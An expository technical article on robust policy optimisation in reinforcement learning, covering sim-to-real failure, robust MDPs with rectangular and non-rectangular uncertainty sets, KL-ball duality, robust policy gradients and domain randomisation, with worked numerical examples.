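# Robust policy optimisation in reinforcement learning: training policies for environments that differ from the training one

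## Why a trained policy fails when its environment changes

Reinforcement learning trains a decision rule, called a policy, by trial and error. An agent (a program, often one that controls a robot) observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Robot policies often learn in a simulator, which is cheap and safe, and then run under different conditions, such as on a heavier machine, on a more slippery floor or with motors that respond late. Robust policy optimisation aims to train policies that keep working despite such differences.

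The failure can be abrupt. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained policies for the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, each at a single torso mass (3, 6 or 9), and tested them at other masses. Even a slightly different mass made the hopper fall over when it tried to move forward. They also trained a policy at the average values of mass, friction, joint damping and joint inertia, and tested it over a grid of other values. It scored 1,710 on average, but 646 or lower in a quarter of the tests. A hopper that stays upright for a whole episode scores roughly 2,500.

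A policy does not always fail when its environment changes, though. In *SmallSatSim* (2026), a simulator for small robots in microgravity, policies trained with the common algorithm PPO on one fixed set of dynamics succeeded in every test episode, including those with altered thrust and outside disturbances. Perhaps a drifting satellite has more time to correct an error than a hopper in mid-stride.

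### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a reward $r(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a transition model $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

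To compare environments, we describe each one by a parameter $p$, which can be a single number, such as torso mass, or a list of numbers. We write $\mathcal{M}(p)$ for the environment with parameter $p$ and $P_p$ for its transition model. The state and action spaces are the same for every $p$.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. If it is a neural network with weights $\theta$, write $\pi_\theta$. The return of one episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, and the policy's return in environment $p$ is the expected value of that sum:

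$$\eta(\pi,p) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Three further quantities do most of the work in training. The value function $V^\pi_p(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards. $Q^\pi_p(s,a)$ is the same thing when the first action is $a$ and the policy takes over afterwards. Their difference, $A^\pi_p(s,a) = Q^\pi_p(s,a) - V^\pi_p(s)$, is the advantage: how much better action $a$ is than what the policy does on average in that state. The policy gradient, the direction in which to move the weights, is then

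$$\nabla_\theta\, \eta(\pi_\theta,p) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,p}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t A^{\pi_\theta}_p(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

Policy-gradient methods run some episodes, then make the actions with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. PPO and its predecessor TRPO both work this way, and both limit how far one update may move the policy.

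Every term on the right depends on $p$. If training uses a single environment $p_0$, the states and advantages are specific to $p_0$, and the update carries no information about any other value of $p$. If two ways of hopping score equally well at mass 6 but one of them tips over at 6.5, the gradient does not favour the sturdier one.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that a policy can score very well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's modelling errors and corner cases. Its score then depends on features that reality lacks.

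### How a small difference grows

Over long episodes, a small error in the transition model often causes a large error in the return. Suppose a walker earns 1 per step until it falls and nothing afterwards, with $\gamma = 0.99$. If it never falls, its return is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. If the floor changes so that each step carries a 1% chance of a fall, the return drops to $1/(1-0.99\times 0.99)$, which is about 50.

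In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) writes the values of any fixed policy as $V = (I-\gamma L)^{-1} r$, where $L$ is the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under that policy and $r$ is its expected one-step rewards. The inverse adds up the effect of $L$ over all future steps, so an error in $L$ recurs at each step.

Two measures of the difference between distributions are common in this literature. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0.01 between the walker's safe and slippery floors. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average of $\log(P/Q)$ under $P$. It is also about 0.01 when $P$ is the safe floor and $Q$ is the slippery one. KL is not symmetric, and swapping the two floors makes it infinite because a fall then has positive probability under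 $P$ and zero probability under $Q$.

Even policies trained to be robust show the same sensitivity in benchmarks. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the strongest methods in their library under combinations of disturbances on a hopping task and a pushing task. Changes to the dynamics reduced performance the most in both tasks. Delays alone reduced the hopper's score by about two thirds, because it falls when it corrects its balance too late.

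### What can change

An environment can change in several ways, and a method that handles one may do nothing for another. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies changes by which part of the interaction differs and when. It counts something as a change only if the rule that generates the interaction is different. For example, obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule don't count as a change, even though their positions differ at each step, but the transition model has changed if they start to move two cells per step.

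The simplest case is a parameter that is unknown but fixed, such as a torso mass that nobody has measured exactly but that does not change between steps. Memory helps in this case. In an example from Grand-Clément, the agent chooses between two actions in a starting state. One leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with a reward of 0, and the agent then returns to the start. An unknown fixed parameter determines which action leads to the reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy without memory can guarantee a return of at most 2.37, by tossing a coin each time. A policy that remembers the outcome of its first try guarantees 4.29.

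The advantage disappears if the switch can take either position before each choice, because the first outcome then gives no information about the next one. The guarantee returns to 2.37. A payload that shifts or a gust of wind can also change the environment during an episode, so a robustness claim needs to state whether $p$ stays fixed within an episode.

A transition model estimated from data can be wrong even if the true environment never changes. If a robot slipped in 10 of 100 recorded steps, the 95% confidence interval for the true probability of a slip is about 5% to 18%. More data narrows that interval, but it does not remove real differences between environments, such as variation in weight across a fleet of robots. Wibowo and colleagues therefore do not count model error as a change in the environment. The danger for the policy is much the same, because it was trained on transitions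 that it will not meet.

The simulator also lacks some effects altogether. Aljalbout and colleagues list many: battery voltage sags under load, which reduces motor torque; gears have play; parts wear and heat up; and surfaces in contact stick and slip in ways that simplified contact models miss. No value of $p$ reproduces these effects. Varying mass and friction over a wide range still does not simulate a drop in battery voltage, and no guarantee over the simulated range covers it.

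The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment, and the performance gap is the difference between a policy's returns in the two. Eliminating the reality gap is not feasible, and it is not necessary if the policy tolerates the differences that remain. The performance gap is a poor target by itself, because a policy that makes a robot fall over immediately in both environments has a performance gap of zero.

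The policy network can change too. Engineers who put a large network on a small onboard computer may prune it (remove some of its weights) or quantise it (store the weights with fewer digits). The environment responds as before, but the action probabilities differ from those learned in training. Wibowo and colleagues call this a policy-implementation shift, and none of the studies they mapped had tested for one.

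Robust policy optimisation, in the sense used here, concerns changes to the transition model $P(s' \mid s,a)$. Corrupted observations are a separate problem, because a noisy sensor or a blurred camera changes the policy's input but not $P$. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds this distinction into its benchmark, with separate modules that disturb observations, actions and the environment. A disturbed action is closer to a change in dynamics, because the same state and command now lead to different next states. A policy can be much more robust to changed dynamics than to corrupted observations. Chen and colleagues tested a robot policy driven by camera images and language on a battery-insertion task. At the largest disturbances, it kept 95% of its normal performance under altered gravity but 33% under image blur.

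### Average, worst case and the worst fraction

An ensemble is a collection of environments that share states and actions but differ in $p$. A policy has a separate return in each environment, so we have to choose how to combine these returns into a single number. As an example, we use four equally likely environments and two policies.

| | Returns in the four environments | Average return | Worst-case return | Mean of the worst half |
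|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100, 100, 100, 0 | 75 | 0 | 50 |
| Policy B | 70, 70, 70, 60 | 67.5 | 60 | 65 |

The average return is the mean of $\eta(\pi,p)$ under the stated distribution of $p$, and it is higher for A. The worst-case return is the minimum of $\eta(\pi,p)$ over the ensemble, and it is 60 higher for B. The last column shows the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, here with $\alpha = 0.5$. It is also higher for B.

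CVaR ranges from the worst case at $\alpha = 0.25$, where it covers only the single worst environment, to the average at $\alpha = 1$. The two policies tie at $\alpha = 0.75$, where each scores 66.7, and B is the better choice at any smaller $\alpha$.

The average and CVaR need a probability for each environment, and those probabilities can determine which policy scores higher. If the environment in which A fails has a probability of 1% instead of 25%, A's average rises to 99 and B's to only 69.9. The worst case needs only a list of possible environments, so A still scores 0. This makes it the safer measure when nobody can justify a choice of probabilities, but a very pessimistic one when the list includes an unrealistic environment.

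Reversals like this occur in real results. *RE-SAC* (2026) reports tests of several algorithms on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, over 40 tasks with changing dynamics. The RE-SAC algorithm had a mean return of 3,866 overall and 1,208 over its worst quarter of tasks. DSAC, which learns the whole distribution of returns, would rank first by overall mean, which works out at about 4,640, but its mean over its worst quarter was only 383.

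### Where the idea comes from

Control engineers were the first to design for the worst case. In robust control, a branch of control theory, they design a controller for the worst model in a set, typically without assigning probabilities to the models. Rajeswaran and colleagues observed that most results in robust control concern linear systems or finite MDPs, which often cannot capture a complex real task.

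Grand-Clément traces the first paper on robust MDPs to 1973. The modern theory dates from 2005, when Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published robust versions of dynamic programming, the method of computing the value of a state from the values of its successors. Their versions use the worst transition model in an uncertainty set at each step. They rely on rectangularity, which means that the adversary may choose the transitions of each state and action independently of the rest.

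From about 2016, researchers returned to the question with neural network policies trained in simulators. The hopper has 12 continuous state variables, too many for a table of states, so Rajeswaran and colleagues trained on an ensemble of simulated hoppers and concentrated on the worst episodes. In 2017, Lerrel Pinto and colleagues added an adversary that pushes the robot during training. In 2018, Xue Bin Peng and colleagues drew the simulator's physical parameters at random, which is known as domain randomisation. These methods can handle problems too large for the 2005 algorithms, but they do not guarantee the best worst-case policy, because gradient steps on a neural network can stall at a local optimum and a finite sample of environments can miss the worst one.

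## Optimising the worst case over a set of transition models

A robust Markov decision process (robust MDP) replaces the single transition model of an ordinary MDP with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of them, the uncertainty set. Write $\eta(\pi,P)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ under model $P$. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \eta(\pi,P).$$

The inner minimum is the worst-case return of $\pi$, and the outer maximum selects the policy with the highest worst-case return. We can read this as a game in which we choose a policy, and then an adversary who knows our choice picks the model that gives the lowest return. The adversary is only a way of describing the minimum and does not imply that the real environment is hostile.

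If the true model lies in $\mathcal{P}$, the policy's expected return is at least the max-min value. When $\mathcal{P}$ is built from data and contains the true model with 95% probability, this guarantee holds with at least 95% probability. If the true model lies outside $\mathcal{P}$, the guarantee does not apply. A larger set is more likely to contain the true model, but it makes the policy more conservative. Some set shapes also make the optimisation problem intractable.

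### Rectangular sets and the robust Bellman equation

A set $\mathcal{P}$ of transition models is s-rectangular if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state, so that $\mathcal{P}=\prod_s \mathcal{P}_s$. A member of $\mathcal{P}_s$ gives the next-state probabilities for every action in state $s$. The adversary can therefore choose from $\mathcal{P}_s$ in each state independently of its choices in other states. An (s,a)-rectangular set is a product over state-action pairs, $\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$, so the adversary can also choose independently for each action within a state.

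Suppose a robot drives over floor tiles, and its chance of slipping on each tile can be anywhere from 5% to 18%, regardless of the chance on other tiles. The set of transition models this allows is s-rectangular. If the slip probabilities for driving straight and turning on the same tile also vary independently, the set is (s,a)-rectangular. If a single friction coefficient determines the slip probability on every tile, the set is neither.

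To see what rectangularity buys, fix a policy and a model $P$. The values satisfy the ordinary Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

In a rectangular set, the adversary can minimise the right-hand side at each state without restricting its choices at other states. Lowering one state's value never raises another's, because transition probabilities are non-negative. A single model therefore gives the lowest value at all states at once. Grand-Clément makes this precise by treating the adversary's task as an ordinary MDP, in which the "actions" at $s$ are the members of $\mathcal{P}_s$ and the rewards have the opposite sign.

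Putting the policy's choice back in gives the robust Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\ \min_{P_s\in\mathcal{P}_s}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

For an (s,a)-rectangular set it simplifies to

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

The 2005 algorithms of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui are based on this second form. Robust value iteration solves it by starting from any guess for $V$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each application multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.9$, 44 applications bring the error below 1% of its initial size.

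In the (s,a)-rectangular case, the adversary can in effect respond to the action, so some deterministic policy is optimal and randomising gains nothing. In the s-rectangular case, the adversary must choose the transitions for all actions in a state before the policy draws an action, so randomising can help.

### The KL ball, worked through

Most uncertainty sets in practice are balls around a nominal model $P_0$, the best single guess. A KL ball with budget $\delta$ contains every next-state distribution $P$ whose KL divergence from $P_0(\cdot\mid s,a)$ is at most $\delta$. For each state and action, the adversary then solves

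$$\min_P \sum_{s'}P(s')V(s')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)\le\delta.$$

With thousands of possible next states this is a search over thousands of probabilities. Duality reduces it to a search over one number. Attach a price $\beta>0$ to the constraint and minimise $\sum P V+\beta(\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0)-\delta)$ instead. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$P_\beta(s')\propto P_0(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\beta},$$

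which is the nominal distribution tilted towards next states of low value. Substituting it back, and choosing the price that gives the tightest bound, yields the dual:

$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_P[V]=\sup_{\beta>0}\Big\{-\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[e^{-V/\beta}\big]-\beta\delta\Big\}.$$

Suppose two next states have values 10 and 0 and nominal probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so the nominal mean is 9. With a budget of 0.1, the optimal dual variable is $\beta\approx 8.81$. The good outcome's weight is multiplied by $e^{-10/8.81}\approx 0.321$, which gives $0.9\times 0.321\approx 0.289$, and the bad outcome's weight stays at 0.1. After normalising, the bad outcome has probability $0.1/0.389\approx 0.26$, and the worst-case value is about 7.4. The dual gives the same answer, since $-8.81\log 0.389-0.88\approx 7.4$.

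The expectation inside the logarithm is over the nominal model, so samples from an ordinary simulator are enough to estimate it. RAPO, which trains a policy against an adversary, uses this dual for that reason.

The budget applies at every step, so a small one can have a large effect over an episode. In the nominal model, the earlier walker on its slippery floor has a 1% chance of falling at each step and a return of about 50. A KL budget of 0.01 lets the adversary raise the chance of a fall to about 2.7%, which reduces the return to about 27.

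A KL ball includes models in which known failures are more frequent, but none with failures that the simulator cannot produce. If the nominal model gives an event zero probability, every model in the ball does too, since the divergence would otherwise be infinite. A walker that never falls in the simulator therefore keeps its full return of 100 under any KL budget. By contrast, a ball of radius 0.01 in total variation distance includes the floor on which the walker falls 1% of the time.

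### Why a hard minimum over samples breaks the budget

Drawing several next states from the simulator and using the lowest of their values as the worst case ignores the divergence budget. With $N$ different samples, each has weight $1/N$ in the empirical distribution, and moving all the weight to one of them gives a divergence of $\log N$. With two samples, the divergence is already 0.69, which exceeds a budget of 0.1.

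In the example above, the sampled minimum is 10 if every draw is good and 0 otherwise, so it averages $10\times 0.9^N$. That is 8.1 for two samples, 3.5 for ten and 0.05 for fifty, while the true answer for a budget of 0.1 is 7.4 regardless of $N$. The shortcut becomes more pessimistic as the number of samples grows, so more computation eventually makes the answer worse. In the dual, the hard minimum is the limit $\beta\to 0$, which is correct here only if the budget is at least $\log 10\approx 2.3$. Weighting the samples by $e^{-V/\beta}$ and choosing $\beta$ from the dual keeps the intended budget. With continuous next states, the hard minimum is not correct for any finite budget, because a single point has infinite divergence from any density.

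There is a set for which a hard minimum is legitimate, provided it carries a limited weight. Wang and Zou (2022), in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study R-contamination, in which the adversary controls the next state with a small probability $R$ and the nominal model does so the rest of the time. In terms of rewards, the worst-case next-state value is

$$(1-R)\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[V]+R\min_{s'}V(s').$$

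With $R=0.1$, the example gives $0.9\times 9+0.1\times 0=8.1$. The minimum is over all states, so R-contamination, unlike the KL ball, accounts for transitions to states that the nominal model never reaches from the current one. This can also make it very pessimistic. For example, a robot in the middle of a flat floor has to allow for landing at the bottom of the stairs.

### What a nominal policy can lose, and what robustness costs in data

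A policy trained only on the nominal model is not generally guaranteed any protection against the other models in the set. Panaganti and Kalathil (2022) proved in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* that its worst-case return can be as bad as that of a random policy. For example, one route might be worth 100 under the nominal model and 0 under another model in the set, while a second route is worth 99 under both. The nominal policy takes the first route to gain one point, so its worst-case return is 0, the lowest available. The theorem does not establish how often such failures occur. They are not inevitable, since the satellites in SmallSatSim coped with changed dynamics after ordinary training.

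Panaganti and Kalathil also asked how much data a robust policy needs when the nominal model is unknown. Their algorithm draws $N$ next states for every state and action, estimates the nominal model from the counts, builds a ball of models around the estimate and runs robust value iteration. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples sufficient to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case value is as follows.

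| Problem | Sufficient number of samples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | $\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Robust, total variation ball | $\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Robust, KL ball of radius $\delta$ | $\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert\,e^{1/(1-\gamma)}/(\delta^2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ |

With 100 states and $\gamma=0.9$, the second bound is 1,000 times the first, and the exponential in the third adds a further factor of about 22,000. These are upper bounds, so robust learning may need less data. Panaganti and Kalathil trace the extra factors in the total variation bound to a step in their proof and leave open whether they are inherent to the problem.

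### A parameter fixed for good, or chosen anew

Grand-Clément's two-action example, in which an unknown switch determines which action is rewarded, lets us calculate how much the timing of the adversary's choice matters. Each action leads either to a good state, with reward 1, or to a bad state, with reward 0. Action 1 leads to the good state with probability $p$, and action 2 does so with probability $1-p$.

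Suppose first that the adversary fixes $p$ at 0 or 1 for good. A stationary policy, one that uses the same action probabilities at every visit, takes action 1 with some probability $x$. Rewards can arrive at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, so its return is

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\big[xp+(1-x)(1-p)\big].$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the fraction is 4.74. The bracket equals $x$ if $p=1$ and $1-x$ if $p=0$, so $x=1/2$ gives the best guarantee, which is 2.37.

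The policy with memory needs the coin only for its first try, so its return is

$$\gamma\Big(\frac12+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\Big)\approx 4.29$$

for either value of $p$. This is only 0.45 below the return of a policy that knows $p$ from the start. The whole cost of ignorance is half a reward on the first try.

Memory is needed here because the set of models is not convex. It contains $p=0$ and $p=1$ but none of the mixtures between them. The set is still s-rectangular, since only one state has uncertain transitions. If the adversary may fix $p$ anywhere from 0 to 1, it picks $p=1/2$. Both actions then give the reward half of the time, so there is nothing to learn and the guarantee is again 2.37. Grand-Clément proves that a closed, convex, s-rectangular set always has a stationary optimal policy. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, the same holds without convexity.

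| When the adversary sets the switch | Best guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| Once, to 0 or 1 | 4.29 |
| Once, to any value from 0 to 1 | 2.37 |
| Again before every choice | 2.37 |
| Again after seeing every choice | 0 |

In the last row, the adversary can make whichever action the policy took lead to the bad state, as (s,a)-rectangularity would permit in this problem. In general, an adversary that chooses a model from $\mathcal{P}$ at each step, after seeing the state, can do exactly as much harm to a stationary policy as the worst fixed model in the smallest s-rectangular set containing $\mathcal{P}$. If the adversary also sees the action, the same holds for the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set containing $\mathcal{P}$.

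A rectangular set is thus a reasonable description of dynamics that can shift at any moment, such as gusts or a sloshing payload, but not of a fixed torso mass that nobody has measured. A parameter redrawn at random at each step is a milder case. If its distribution is known and the draws are independent of the past, averaging the transition models over that distribution gives an ordinary MDP with no adversary.

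### The price of rectangularity

Suppose a drone must fly east to deliver a parcel and then return west, in a steady wind of unknown direction. A leg against the wind uses 60% of the battery and a leg with the wind uses 30%, so the round trip uses 90% whichever way the wind blows, and the drone gets home. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose the wind separately in each state, so the drone faces a headwind both ways and needs 120%. The robust policy therefore keeps the drone on the ground, even though no single wind direction could produce a headwind on both legs.

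One of Grand-Clément's examples shows how large the gap can be. It has two states, one action, and a reward of 1 whenever the state does not change. A single parameter gives the probability that the next state is the first one, whatever the current state is. If that parameter stays fixed and $\gamma=0.9$, the lowest possible return from the first state is 4.99. The robust Bellman equation gives a value of 0, because minimising separately in each state makes the first state lead to the second and the second to the first, so the state always changes.

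The 0 is still a valid lower bound, because the rectangular set contains the original one. But a policy chosen to maximise such a bound may sacrifice real performance to protect against impossible combinations. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) describe friction and wind by a single vector of weights shared by all transitions. They call worst-case analysis overly pessimistic and optimise an average over the set instead.

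An s-rectangular set already removes part of the excess. In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) give the adversary one budget per state to divide among the actions. If a policy spreads its probability over two actions, the adversary must split its budget between them, whereas an (s,a)-rectangular adversary can use the full amount on each.

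Optimising the worst case used to be slow because every update requires solving a max-min problem. Ho and colleagues reduce this problem to a small number of projections, each of which finds, among the distributions that meet a given condition, the one closest to the nominal distribution. For sets based on any of several norms and divergences, their method runs orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers and is often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary MDP. It is still limited to finite tables of states and actions, which restricts its use in robotics.

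### Without rectangularity

In the true set, states share parameters. The argument for the robust Bellman equation then fails at its first step, because the parameter value that is worst in one state may be the best in another. The adversary has to trade states off against each other, which creates two difficulties.

First, an optimal policy may need memory even if the set is convex. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has two states, and the next state is the first one with a fixed unknown probability $p$, whatever the current state and action. One action is a bet that the state will stay the same, and the other is a bet that it will change. With $\gamma=0.9$, the best stationary policy guarantees $-3.33$, while a policy that observes one transition and then bets accordingly guarantees $-2.66$. Unlike in the switch example, memory still helps when $p$ can take any value from 0 to 1, because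 each visit to one state gives information about what will happen in the other.

Second, even finding the worst-case return of a given policy can be NP-hard, which means nobody knows an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. In one example, a traveller with no choices to make moves between $n$ towns joined by one-way roads, starting at home and earning 1 at each visit home. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of the roads into each town must sum to 1, as must those of the roads out. The adversary therefore can't choose the probabilities for each town separately. The constraint also caps the average time between visits home at $n$ steps, so the return is at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. The adversary can reach that figure only if some round trip passes through every town exactly once. Deciding whether such a trip exists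 is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard.

Grand-Clément shows that, for a convex set of transition models, the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions only if the set is s-rectangular. Without s-rectangularity, other restrictions can still make the problem tractable. Suppose each next-state distribution is a known mixture of a few factor distributions, and the adversary chooses each factor from its own set. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, the worst choice of a factor is the same wherever that factor appears, which makes the problem tractable. If rewards also depend on the next state, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with a single factor.

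Real parameters do not always fit this pattern. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) gives the example of patients whose transitions between health states depend on genetic and demographic factors. These factors are often correlated and can have nonlinear effects.

Wang and Si instead put no restriction on how the transitions are coupled and change the objective to the long-run average reward per step. The adversary picks one model and keeps it. Suppose a policy learns well enough in every model of the set that its total shortfall against the best policy for that model grows more slowly than time. Its average reward then approaches the best achievable in each model. No policy can have a better worst case, so this policy is robustly optimal, and the argument doesn't need a Bellman equation.

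The theorem that such policies exist requires, roughly, that the agent can recover from any state that matters. A hopper that cannot stand up after a fall violates this condition. The long-run average also does not reflect the reward lost during learning, which can be arbitrarily large early on. Wang and Si therefore construct a policy that starts with the best response to the worst model and continually tests whether the data fit that model. It starts to learn only when the test rejects the model. However long the policy runs, its cumulative reward never falls more than a bounded amount short of the robust average.

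### What robust policy gradients prove

Robust value iteration stores a value for every state, which rules it out for robots such as the hopper. A policy-gradient method can instead adjust a network's weights to raise the worst-case return directly. If exactly one model $P^*$ is worst for the current policy, the gradient of the worst-case return is the ordinary policy gradient computed in $P^*$. This suggests a double loop, in which an inner search finds the worst model and an outer step improves the policy. When two models tie for worst, the worst-case return has a kink and the method has to use a subgradient, a generalised slope.

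Wang and Zou proved in 2022 that such a method does not get stuck at a poor policy when it uses R-contamination sets and policies stored as a table of action probabilities. In this setting, the gap between a policy's worst-case value and the best achievable worst-case value is at most a constant times a measure of how much the policy can still improve according to the subgradient. A policy with no direction of improvement left is therefore globally optimal. With exact gradients, a smoothed version of the method comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ steps.

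The constant is $1/((1-\gamma)\mu_{\min})$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest starting probability of any state during training. For 1,000 equally likely starting states and $\gamma=0.99$, it equals 100,000, so a policy whose subgradient is close to zero may still be far from the best. The gradient formula also applies to neural networks, but the proof of global convergence does not.

Later methods cover more types of sets. Ho and colleagues list a mirror-descent method for (s,a)-rectangular sets that relies on an oracle for the robust action values, and methods for generic s-rectangular sets that need more computation. Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026) report in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* that one method for non-rectangular sets and tabular policies has a convergence guarantee, with an additional factor in the rate. Their own double-loop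 method handles continuous-time dynamics and general policy parameterisations. Its error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration if an oracle supplies exact gradients, under smoothness assumptions and a limit on how far the adversary's model may move between updates.

The central step in these proofs, that a flat subgradient implies a near-optimal policy, may hold less widely than people assumed. Veeravalli and colleagues report that Kitamura and colleagues challenged this step in 2026 for general robust MDPs but found that it holds under further assumptions, such as a unique worst model or a regularised objective. Even if a method converges in the long run, its worst-case return may fall from one update to the next. Ruling that out requires a separate tool, a robust version of the performance difference lemma.

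## Averaging over randomised environments

A robust policy gradient has an inner loop that searches for the worst model. Domain randomisation replaces that search with a random draw. It trains one policy on many versions of a simulator and maximises the average return:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\nu}\big[\eta(\pi,p)\big],$$

where $\nu$ is the distribution from which training draws the parameter $p$. The procedure is short.

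1. Choose the parameters to vary, such as masses, friction, motor strength and delays, and a range for each. Engineers usually calibrate the simulator against the real robot first, so that the ranges surround plausible values.
2. At the start of each episode, draw $p$ from $\nu$, often uniformly over the ranges, and keep it until the episode ends.
3. Run the current policy in $\mathcal{M}(p)$ and record the states, actions and rewards.
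4. After a batch of episodes, update the policy with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO, then return to step 2.

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a batch of episodes with different values of $p$ estimates the gradient of the averaged objective. The usual policy update therefore works unchanged. The episodes are independent, so a modern simulator can run thousands of differently built robots at once.

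### A policy that can infer its environment

The policy does not observe $p$, but $p$ stays fixed throughout the episode, so the early steps carry information about it. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, model this as a latent MDP, in which one MDP is drawn at random from a set at the start of each episode and the policy does not observe which. The best policy for a latent MDP generally depends on the history of the episode.

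As in the earlier switch example, a policy with memory can probe the environment and then adapt. Engineers provide this memory by using a recurrent network or by feeding the policy a short stack of recent observations and actions. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, cautions that memory helps only if the history contains informative measurements. A robot that stands still learns little about friction. The value function can receive the true $p$ as an input during training, since only the policy has to run on the real robot.

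### How far the average protects the real environment

Chen and colleagues (2021) bound the regret in the real environment, which is the best return achievable there minus the trained policy's return. Episodes last $H$ steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1, so regret cannot exceed $H$. They assume that the real environment is one of $M$ equally likely simulators and that training finds the history-dependent policy with the highest average return over the simulators.

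Suppose that another policy, which explores, has regret at most $C$ in every simulator. The trained policy has at least as high an average return, so its average regret is also at most $C$. Because regret is never negative and the real environment has weight $1/M$ in the average, the trained policy's regret there is at most $MC$.

It remains to find a good explorer. One candidate visits the states where the simulators differ, rules out those that do not fit and then acts optimally for the one that is left. This works if any two simulators differ by a minimum amount in at least one state and action, and the regret then grows only with $\log^3 H$. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, tighten this to $\log H$. If some simulators are nearly identical, a different explorer gives

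$$\text{regret}=O\big(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\big).$$

Here $D$ is the diameter, a bound on the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. The loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer, which no policy without memory can guarantee. If the diameter is unbounded, as it is for a hopper that cannot stand up after a fall, the regret can be proportional to $H$.

The bound's form is more useful than its numerical value. Ignoring the constant factor, with ten simulators and a diameter of ten steps, the bound is below the trivial limit $H$ only for episodes longer than about 1.7 million steps.

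When the ranges are continuous, a random draw has zero probability of equalling the real value. The bound therefore also requires the return to vary smoothly near the real environment and $\nu$ to give that neighbourhood a positive probability. The bound is divided by this probability, so it gets weaker as the ranges get wider.

### Linear systems

Sharper results exist for the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard problem in control theory. In state $x$, the controller applies the input $u=-Kx$, and the next state is $Ax+Bu$ plus noise. The cost is quadratic in $x$ and $u$. With randomisation, the matrices $A$ and $B$ are drawn at random, and the aim of training is to find the gain $K$ with the lowest average cost.

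*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies linear systems whose matrices are estimated from data. With a suitably chosen sampling distribution, the excess cost of domain randomisation falls at the best possible rate as data accumulate. Designing a controller as if the point estimate were exact achieves the same rate. With little data, worst-case control does better because it can stabilise the system even when the estimates are coarse.

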